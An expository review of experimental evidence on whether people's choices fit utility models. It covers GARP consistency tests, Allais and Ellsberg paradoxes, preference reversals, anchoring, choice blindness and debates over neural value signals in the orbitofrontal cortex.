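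Calling this waste assumes that her preferences stayed the same. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, point out that a conflict could mean either that she has steady preferences and shops badly, or that she shops perfectly and her preferences changed between markets. We cannot tell which from the purchases alone. Experimenters make it less likely that preferences will change by collecting all the choices in one sitting and giving each person only one of the bundles she chose, picked at random, so that nobody has already eaten her fill of apples when she makes the next choice.

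### Children, students and the Dutch public

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) tested 31 children aged about seven, 42 aged about eleven, and 55 undergraduates in Oregon. Each page of an 11-page booklet listed three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, and participants circled the one they liked best. After giving everyone a chance to change their answers, the researchers picked a page and gave participants the bundle they had circled on it.

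The seven-year-olds averaged 4.3 violations of GARP, the eleven-year-olds 2.1 and the undergraduates 2.0, while someone choosing at random would average more than eight. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds had no violations, compared with 62% of the eleven-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates. So even the seven-year-olds chose much more consistently than chance, and the eleven-year-olds did about as well as the undergraduates. Harbaugh and his co-authors warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, since people who pass one test might fail a harder one.

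Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) set a harder test in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*. They had 93 students and staff at Berkeley each make 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts. Participants knew that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The price of a token in each account changed from one decision to the next. A very cautious person would put the same number of tokens in both accounts, to get the same amount whichever one paid. When the two accounts were equally likely to pay, someone who cared only about the average payout would put everything in the one with the cheaper tokens.

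Most participants were very consistent. Over 50 decisions at constantly changing prices, their average index was 0.94. Of the 93 participants, 60 scored above 0.95, which means they lost less than 5% to inconsistency, though only 16 had no violations at all. They also differed greatly from one another. One participant nearly always split the tokens evenly. Another split them evenly when the prices were close, but bet everything on the cheaper account when they were far apart. These results are about as favorable to utility models as a defender could expect, because most people chose consistently or nearly so while balancing safety and gain in their own ways.

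The general public did somewhat worse. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) gave 25 such decisions to 1,182 Dutch adults, whose consistency scores averaged 0.88. People under 35 averaged 0.92, and those 65 or over averaged 0.84. In the published version, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report that a one-standard-deviation rise in consistency is associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Whatever helps someone handle a graph on a screen may also help them manage their savings, so this doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

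Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants scored well by putting almost everything in the same account every time, even when it was the more expensive one. That satisfies GARP perfectly, since they chose as if they cared only about what happened when that account paid out. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so the cheaper one offered the same chance of a larger payout. To detect such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of every decision, with the accounts swapped, and scored the enlarged set. The average score fell to 0.73, and only 2% of people had no violations. Many participants' choices therefore fitted some utility function, but not one that makes much sense for a gamble.

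### Why a pass may mean little

Two choices can conflict only if each option was affordable when the person chose the other. If someone is richer in March than in February and prices haven't changed, nothing she buys in those two months can violate GARP, so everyone would pass a test made up only of such comparisons.

Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random to find out how demanding their test was. With 50 decisions, all of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.60. With 25 decisions, 4.3% had no violations. With only 10, as in many earlier experiments, 20.2% had no violations and about half scored above 0.9. The options offered matter as well as the number of decisions. Harbaugh's booklet had only 11 pages, but the options on them overlapped enough that just 2% of simulated random choosers had no violations.

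Supermarket records usually give a weaker test, because prices and incomes seldom move in ways that make budgets cross. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They worked out how much meat and how many vegetables each customer had bought in each of 24 months, and had the customers make 22 decisions of the two-account kind. The average index was about 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other.

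| Who chose | Decisions each | Average index | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds (Harbaugh and colleagues) | 11 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Eleven-year-olds (same study) | 11 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (same study) | 11 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Berkeley students and staff (Choi and colleagues) | 50 | 0.94 | 17% |
| Dutch adults (Choi and colleagues) | 25 | 0.88 | 23% |
| Chinese shoppers, experiment (Chen and colleagues) | 22 | 0.94 | 28% |
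| The same shoppers, supermarket | 24 months | 0.95 | 16% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills, as many psychologists think intelligence is, rather than a general ability. Some of their other results fit this idea. In a second experiment, 302 people divided money between two risky accounts, divided money between themselves and a stranger, and spent a food budget on ham and tomatoes. Their consistency scores on the three tasks were modestly correlated, at between 0.25 and 0.41.

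However, the supermarket score may be a poor measure. Shoppers' scores for one pair of years correlated with their scores for another pair at only 0.11 to 0.19, so the score can't be expected to predict much else. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person scored higher than she would have with her spending pattern shuffled between rounds. In the experiment 77% of people clearly did, but in the supermarket only 23% did. So the high supermarket average is weak evidence that these shoppers were maximising anything.

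People look much less consistent in more detailed records. Crawford and Pless analysed every barcode that 1,664 Danish households scanned in 2015, day by day, and found an average index of 0.51, where earlier studies of monthly totals had found 0.97 and 0.99. Taken at face value, this means that households waste almost half of their everyday budget, which is hard to believe. A household buys only a tiny fraction of all products on any day, so Crawford and Pless had to fill in about 98% of the prices by drawing at random from those they had seen on other days. Needs also change from day to day. A family that runs out of soap on Monday and cheese on Tuesday will look inconsistent if each was a little cheaper on the other day. Crawford and Pless reply that an artefact of daily data would not be related to people's feelings, and they found that shoppers who reported stress or anxiety chose more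 consistently. That suggests the index reflects something real about how carefully people shop, but it doesn't show that they waste anywhere near half their budget.

### Allais and Ellsberg

GARP requires only that some utility function fits a person's choices. Expected utility theory requires more, and the best-known evidence against it comes from two thought experiments. In 1953, Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. Under expected utility theory, a person should prefer the certain million only if 0.11 × U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U($0), but preferring the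 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse.

How often people break the independence axiom in this way depends a good deal on the gambles. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) used a milder problem with small prizes and no certain outcomes. They offered 308 people in Britain and Germany two gambles worth 12 pounds or euros on average, and separately offered the same two gambles with every chance of winning cut in half. About a third of them broke independence the first time they saw these problems.

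Some of Allais's pattern may also come from simple error, as recent work cited by Chen and colleagues suggests. This could happen in the version of the problem with $1 million and $3 million, where cutting every chance of winning by a third also shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options by a third. An error of the same size will then reverse more choices in the later pair. People who slightly prefer the $1 million option in both pairs will choose the $3 million option by mistake more often in the later one, so as a group they will appear to follow Allais's pattern.

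In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a problem with unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect fewer than 30 yellow ones. These expectations contradict each other, because the black and yellow balls total 60.

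In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) show that someone can dislike unknown odds and still maximise a utility function. They analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay. The middle account had a known chance of one in three, and the other two had unknown chances adding up to two in three. Suppose tokens for the three accounts cost 1, 2 and 3, and a participant buys 2, 3 and 1 of them respectively. When the prices are 3, 2 and 1, she buys 1, 3 and 2. Both times she buys the most tokens for the account whose chance she knows, although one of the others is cheaper, and no single set of probabilities can justify both purchases. But at each set of prices, the purchase she makes costs 11 and the other would cost 13, which is more than she has to spend. Her choices therefore do not violate GARP, and they fit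 a consistent ranking that includes a dislike of unknown odds.

People were about as consistent in that experiment as in a matching one where they knew all the odds. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP perfectly, and none fitted expected utility perfectly. When Dembo and colleagues measured how closely people's choices fitted expected utility, about 29% scored above 0.9. This rose to 50% when they used whichever of two more flexible models fitted each person better. The sample divided almost evenly between those two models, so no single theory of uncertainty suited everybody.

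Two recent analyses of how people choose when they know the odds seem to disagree, but both can be right. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, studied three experiments, each with over a thousand participants, and found many people with a cost-efficiency index close to 1 whose choices were still far from expected utility. Dembo and colleagues found that the standard rival theories can do little better. Much of the distance from expected utility comes from people ranking options inconsistently or choosing gambles that are worse whatever their attitude to risk, for example by putting their tokens in the expensive account. The standard rivals, including those designed to explain Allais's pattern, rule out those choices too.

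### Circular preferences, or changeable ones?

Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people have circular preferences, which neither Allais's pattern nor Ellsberg's involves. He used five gambles, from $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24 to $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Each step down lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance slightly. Between neighbouring gambles, some participants chose the bigger prize because the chances looked much the same. Between the first and last gambles, they chose the better chance because the difference was obvious. Tversky had picked these participants because they had shown signs of this pattern in an earlier session.

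He showed each pair many times, and people did not always answer in the same way, so the circles were in what a person chose most often. Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues objected in 2011 that this needn't mean that anyone ever had a circular preference. Someone's ranking might vary with her mood, so that she ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B a third of the time. None of these rankings is circular, but she will choose A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A.

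Changing moods can explain only some patterns of inconsistent choice. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person's choices come from a mix of rankings, the percentages of the time they make each of these three choices can't add up to more than 200. If someone made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 270, which no mix of rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that nearly everyone they tested stayed within limits of this kind.

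The evidence since then mostly favours them. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 90% of participants whoviewed the gambles were consistent in the sense that if they chose gamble A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also chose A over C at least half the time. Nobody chose in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) every time. But unlike Tversky, Dohmen and Gerasimou did not design their gambles to tempt people into circles, so they may have missed some people who would have chosen that way.

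Firmly held circular preferences therefore seem to be rare, and to need carefully designed options to bring them out. This only partly defends utility models. A woman whose ranking changes with her mood doesn't count as having circular preferences, because she has no single ranking. For the same reason, one fixed utility function describes her no better than it describes Tversky's participants.

### Mistakes by people's own lights

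Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of expected utility under uncertainty, once reversed one of his own preferences to fit his axioms and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, defenders of utility theory could fairly describe violations of the axioms as mistakes.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, wanted their choices to follow six axioms, including transitivity and independence. They showed the axioms as simple diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each axiom, participants could have their choices between lotteries determined by the rule or choose for themselves. About 85% chose the rule. Only about 10% accepted opposite rules, such as one requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A, so participants were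 not just agreeing with everything.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies to provoke violations. Of those who had endorsed transitivity, 43% broke it, and of those who had endorsed independence, 75% did. People who had endorsed a rule were no less likely to break it than people who hadn't. The researchers then showed participants each rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. In 47% of cases people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict unresolved.

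By this evidence, people considered about half of their violations mistakes, and they were more than three times as likely to give up their choices as to give up the axiom. This is the best evidence defenders of utility theory have that people accept it as a standard. But in more than a third of cases, people saw the conflict and left it in place, though they could have removed it with a click. Perhaps they didn't care, or perhaps they liked both the general rule and the particular choices that broke it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes this method and a rival one as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". People who revise their choices after a lesson in consistency may be discovering what they wanted all along, or they may be learning to want consistency.

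Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 participants the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without teaching them anything or telling them how any lottery had turned out. Participants could put off a choice at a small cost. The share who chose as if they had one strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the fifth. Over the same period, the share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24% to 40%, and the share whose choices broke transitivity fell from 25% to 12%.

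The participants got no feedback, so they can't have learned which choices paid best. They may have worked out what they preferred, or they may have settled on a rule. The average time per decision fell from about 21 seconds to 8, which is consistent with either explanation. Putting off choices was one kind of departure that did not decline with practice. In every round, about 15% of people put off at least one choice, mostly when the lotteries were hard to compare. If these people had gaps in their preferences, seeing the same lotteries again did not fill them.

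Across all 75 decisions, 26% of the participants made choices that fitted a single ranking. More than half of those participants did so only because Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed that someone who switches between two lotteries may like them equally. That assumption is often reasonable, but they also quote a 1959 warning by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that anyone who treats every inconsistency as indifference will find indifference everywhere.

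### What consistent choosers want

Before testing undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried their booklet of choices between bundles of chips and juice on economics graduate students and faculty. These participants knew the theory and said afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of choosing inconsistently. Most picked extreme bundles because they knew this would keep their choices consistent, and they thought less about which snacks they would enjoy. An observer who saw only their answers would have inferred that they had stable and rather lopsided tastes in snacks.

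People can also choose consistently without weighing their options. Three of the participants at Berkeley nearly always put ten tokens in each account and the rest in the cheaper one, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people who pass such tests are often following simple rules that mimic a utility function. Even when someone does weigh the options, the test shows only how she ranks them in that task. She may want the money for her rent or for her sister, or may just want to seem sensible to the experimenter, and she could divide her tokens the same way in each case.

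## Do people look up their preferences or form them when asked?

A woman who has ordered the same curry every Friday for ten years seems to look up her preference. If the restaurant stops serving it, she has to form a new one. She may remember similar dishes, compare each dish on the menu with those listed near it, and avoid one because its description includes the word "oily".

Utility models usually assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it, and that choosing reveals it. Many psychologists think that in most choices people construct their preferences when asked, partly from how the question is put. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe these views as two polar schools of thought. They report that most researchers hold a position in between, in which people construct preferences for things that are new to them.

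People could choose consistently within one sitting whether they look up their preferences or form them when asked. But if they look up a stored preference, they should give the same answer even when an experimenter asks for it in another way, whereas an answer formed on the spot could change.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people about the same bets in two ways. The bets came in pairs that were worth about the same on average: a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a bigger one. People first chose between the two bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

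Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a record of how one college student answered. He was playing for points that he could exchange for money.

| Bet | If he wins | If he loses | Average value | His three selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | −100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | −150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

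He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but he always put a higher price on the long shot. No single utility function gives both answers. If his final prices are honest, he is indifferent between the long shot and 550 points, and between the safe bet and 400 points:

EU(long shot) = U(550) > U(400) = EU(safe bet)

So he should choose the long shot. Any single ranking that puts 550 points above 400 leads to the same conclusion, regardless of the details of expected utility. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the trader could repeat the process.

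Reversals like his were common. In the largest experiment, 173 students considered six such pairs, and 73% of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, because they rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not.

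Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. People have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the prizes affected only the prices they gave. If people were looking up one stored value for each bet, both features should have affected both answers.

 

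The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from poor experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when nothing depended on their answers, and 70% did so when they played for money. Collins and James (2015) also describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences.

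### Arbitrary prices, orderly choices

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates, a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something at these prices. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

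Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. A student whose digits are 25, and who is therefore asked whether she would pay $25, could say yes or no to the ordinary wine. If she says yes, she will also say yes to the rare one, and her later prices have to fit both answers. Someone who remembered all her past choices and kept her new ones consistent with them could pass every test of choice consistency, even though her first answer was arbitrary.

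The researchers then tested something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched tone. They played it to 132 people and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. People then named their own prices for hearing tones of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more for longer tones, and the gap between them had not closed after nine rounds.

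In a version with longer tones and higher pay, social security numbers again affected how much people asked to be paid, but not how they ranked the tone against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. So people seem to have had a fairly settled dislike of the noise, but no settled price for putting up with it.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, argues that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. In one experiment, students offered money when asked how much they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, while other students named a fee when asked how much they would need to be paid to listen.

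Attempts to replicate anchoring have had mixed results. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*) had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a die to produce a price, and asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. People with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 19 studies, Ioannidis and his co-authors found anchoring only where people might have taken the number as a hint about the price, though few of the studies had used a plainly random number. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported that they could not replicate the experiment with sounds, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*) argue that the replication's results were entirely consistent with the original.

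The original experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a random number changes what people will pay for familiar goods. Taking a hint about the price of wine is sensible, because the shop price is what the bottle would cost elsewhere. But a hint about what to charge for hearing a noise again is useful only to someone who doesn't already have a price in mind.

### Defending a choice one did not make

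In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people notice when they are given the option they turned down. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of the 15 trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph.

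People noticed the swap immediately only about 13% of the time, or at most 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later found it among supermarket customers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

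Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what led someone to choose. It doesn't show that people had no preference when they pointed. They may have had a weak one and forgotten it, and some may have been too polite to complain. In a follow-up published in 2014, people who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A false belief about their choice seems to have changed their preference.

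### Liking an option more after choosing it

True beliefs about past choices may have a similar effect. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household articles, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate everything again. On average, they rated the article they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this as a way of reducing the discomfort of giving something up.

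Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this result could appear even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 out of 8 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but her ratings vary a little and she first gives both a 5. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she will probably give the toaster about 6 and the lamp about 4. The ratings have moved 2 points apart in favour of what she chose, but only because her choice reflected a difference in liking that her first ratings had missed.

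Researchers can measure this error by having some people choose only after rating the items twice, so that the choice can't have affected either rating. Chen and Risen found that the ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart in that group too, so Brehm's method exaggerates the effect of choosing.

Tali Sharot and her colleagues avoided the problem differently. They told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too fast to read, when the screen actually showed nonsense. These choices couldn't reveal a preference, but people still rated a destination higher after learning they had "chosen" it. Ratings didn't rise when a computer had chosen for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and her colleagues covered 43 studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which suggests that choosing changes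 preferences modestly.

### Value as a rank among remembered examples

If people construct values, they need some way of doing it. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed one in 2006, called decision by sampling. Someone who wants to judge how good $4 is brings some other sums to mind, from memory or from her surroundings, and counts how many of them $4 beats:

value of $4 = (remembered sums smaller than $4) ÷ (all remembered sums)

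Suppose she can choose between a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20, and has ten other sums in mind, ranging from $1 to $10. Three of the ten are below $3.20 and four more are between $3.20 and $4.00. Each payoff's value is the share of the ten sums it exceeds, so $4.00 has a value of 0.7 and $3.20 has a value of 0.3. In the full model she ranks the chances too, but if she takes them at face value, the first gamble is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.23, so she chooses the first.

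Now suppose that six of the ten sums are below $3.20 and the other four are above $4.00. Both prizes are larger than six of the sums, so the chance of $4.00 is worth 0.36 and the chance of $3.20 is worth 0.46, and she takes the chance of $3.20. Her choice has changed only because she remembered different sums.

The model also offers an explanation for why extra money seems to matter less as sums grow. People come across small sums more often than large ones, so going from $100 to $200 passes many of the sums they remember, while going from $10,000 to $10,100 passes hardly any. On this account, people have no utility curve in their heads, though an economist would draw this pattern as a curve that flattens out.

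Evidence that recent experience changes people's choices in this way has weakened. According to *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, Stewart's group withdrew one of its main conclusions after finding that its statistical methods could not reliably recover people's utility curves. Several other experiments had changed both the range and the ranks of the sums people saw, so either could have caused the results.

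The new test kept the range the same. Its 728 participants first made choices involving mostly small or mostly large sums, then all faced the same gambles. There was strong evidence that the earlier sums did not have the effect the model predicts on which gambles people chose or how strongly they preferred them. But people valued the same sums and chances differently when the experimenters described them as online jobs with a given chance of payment. The first result counts against ranking as the mechanism, at least for choices between two gambles, but the second supports the broader idea that preferences depend on context.

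In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) defend ranking for a different kind of choice, such as a university choosing between a candidate with a better research record and one with better teaching scores. They argue that the selectors have no common scale of value for trading research against teaching, but can still rank the candidates on each. They leave out gambles because other researchers have questioned whether gambles represent everyday choices. That is a fair reason not to treat the failed test as decisive, but ranking still needs a successful test.

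### Does experience uncover stable preferences?

Plott continued to defend stable preferences after failing to eliminate preference reversals. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people facing an unfamiliar task may act on impulse, but with practice, feedback and real incentives they work out what they wanted all along. On this view, early mistakes in a laboratory are poor evidence of a person's preferences.

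Some evidence fits this well. John List gave people at a sports card show one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept the one they had, while experienced traders swapped nearly half the time, as we would expect if they chose the one they liked better. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether made preference reversals less common in 1996 experiments with repeated auctions.

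But if experience uncovers preferences that people already had, their valuations should end up the same whatever price they first consider. Ariely and his co-authors tested this by having groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to hear the unpleasant tone. Some groups had first considered hearing it for 10 cents and others for $1. Over nine rounds, bids grew more alike within each group, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge. The average payment per tone was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups.

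Ariely and his co-authors also note that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids towards the market price. Auctions may therefore reduce reversals partly by giving everyone the same number to follow. Ioannidis and his co-authors found something similar when people traded wine. The gap between a person's price and their group's average fell from €2.06 before trading to €1.64 afterwards. People may have copied one another, or sensibly used others' bids to estimate the shop price.

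Dohmen and Gerasimou found that practice also makes choices more consistent even without a market or any feedback. The participants who became consistent had higher cognitive ability than those who did not, and consistency was correlated with doing well at verbal reasoning and at a task involving sequences of letters and numbers. This fits Plott's idea that they were working out what they wanted, but they could also have been better at remembering their earlier answers and sticking to them.

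Experience clearly removes some mistakes, especially those that cost people money, but the evidence that it uncovers an existing preference is much weaker. People who heard the tone repeatedly had many chances to learn what avoiding it was worth to them, yet the prices they named still depended on the first number they had considered.

### Choices people care about

Most of these experiments involve small bets, odd noises or strangers' faces, and people may have firmer preferences about things that matter to them. Ariely's idea of a range allows for this, since people readily accept or refuse a price that falls outside it. The bus driver would not abandon her children for any wage, however her manager worded the offer. But whether she thinks a free Saturday is worth £60 or £120 may well depend on which figure he mentions first. She could love her children for their own sake and still have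 no fixed rate for trading time with them against money.

Deep commitments are also hard to test with these methods. Walasek and Brown note that people feel some things should not be for sale and some trades are taboo. If an experimenter asked someone for the lowest price at which she would sell a friendship, she would probably refuse to name one, so the experimenter couldn't compare her prices with her choices.

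Hall and Johansson have also tried their swapping trick on moral and political opinions. In a 2012 study, 160 people filled in a survey of moral views, and the researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements in it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of the participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. However, agreeing with a survey statement takes much less commitment than living by it.

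In a 2013 study of a more serious decision, Scott Halpern and his colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients a form for recording what care they wanted near the end of life. When comfort was already ticked as the goal, 77% of patients chose it. When nothing was ticked, 61% chose comfort, and when longer life was ticked, 43% did. Hardly anyone changed their answer after the researchers explained what they had done. About a third of the patients seem to have chosen comfort or longer life because it was already ticked, while the rest would probably have made the same choice whichever of the two was ticked.

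## Does the brain hold one value or reward that people maximise?

People's answers might depend on the question even if their brains held a fixed value for every option, since something could distort the value before they answer. Many neuroscientists think the brain holds such values on a single scale and chooses by comparing them. Economists don't usually make that claim. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry but doesn't need to know any.

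Researchers who study learning make the related claim that the brain produces a reward signal and that people act to maximise reward. In this debate, value is the worth the brain gives an option before a choice, and reward is what the brain registers when the outcome arrives. Either could exist in the brain without being people's final goal.

### Neurons that follow value

The best evidence for a common scale comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of apple juice or three drops of grape, then one drop of apple is worth three of grape to that monkey, and researchers can use this rate to work out the value of any other offer.

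*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons identified in such experiments. Offer value cells fire according to the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen juice cells fire according to which juice the monkey takes. Chosen value cells fire according to the value of the juice it takes, so they should fire about as much for one drop of apple as for three drops of grape. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports cells whose activity combined the type of juice, the amount and the effort needed to get it.

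These cells seem to help produce choices. Weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted the monkeys' comparison of values without changing the values of the offers. Nathalie Camille and her colleagues found in 2011 that damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes made people more likely to violate GARP, the consistency test for purchases. Walasek and Brown also review brain-scan studies in which activity in the same few regions reflected amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes.

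Defenders think this evidence solves an old problem. Economists infer values from choices and then use those values to explain the choices, which looks circular. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that neural activity removes the circularity by providing a second way to measure value.

### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values at all. They accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with value. But they argue that a common scale requires the brain to give each option a number before comparing options, that this number can't depend on the alternatives, and that most recordings don't show this.

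In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. When monkeys see two options in turn, neural activity after the second tends to follow the difference between them. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) also reports this pattern.

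Defenders have a good answer to part of this. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it may have to adjust its responses to the range of values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, offer value cells respond more steeply when that range is narrow, yet changing the range did not change which juices the monkeys preferred. Some later stage must therefore correct for the adjustment, which keeps preferences between juices stable. Even so, nobody can read an option's value from one of these cells without knowing what else was on offer.

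Hayden and Niv also point out that value is correlated with many other things. A better juice attracts more attention and makes the animal act more vigorously. Neurons might even be signalling which juice it is, rather than its value. If an experiment has three juices and each neuron responds to them in a random order, one neuron in six will fire in order of value by chance, and another one in six in the reverse order. Recordings do show that activity rises with value in some neurons and falls in others, but in most it is unrelated to value.

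They propose a stricter test. If neurons measure value, a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers of juice should produce about the same activity as a single 0.10 ml offer. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

Their broadest objection is that no experiment could distinguish neurons for value from neurons for preference, because researchers can measure value only by what the animal prefers. This seems too pessimistic. If researchers could record the neural response to each of several new foods and use those responses to predict every choice between them, they would have some reason to trust the neural measure, even though they first calibrated it on choices.

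### Choosing without utilities

*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) shows how someone could choose exactly like a utility maximiser without giving any option a utility. Suppose a woman can choose between a 50% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7. If she maximises her average winnings, she multiplies each prize by its probability, gets $5.00 and $5.60, and takes the second gamble.

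She could instead compare the chances with each other and the prizes with each other. The chances differ by 30 percentage points, or 46% of their average, and the prizes differ by $3, or 35% of their average. Because the chances differ more in proportion, she ignores the prizes and takes the better chance, which again means the second gamble. Piantadosi and Hayden prove that this rule picks the same gamble as multiplication for any two gambles of this kind. The rule still works if she distorts the chances or values each extra dollar less than the last, and a version of it covers choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They also argue that, under plausible assumptions, the two methods would produce similar brain activity, so a brain signal that correlates with value doesn't show that the brain computes value.

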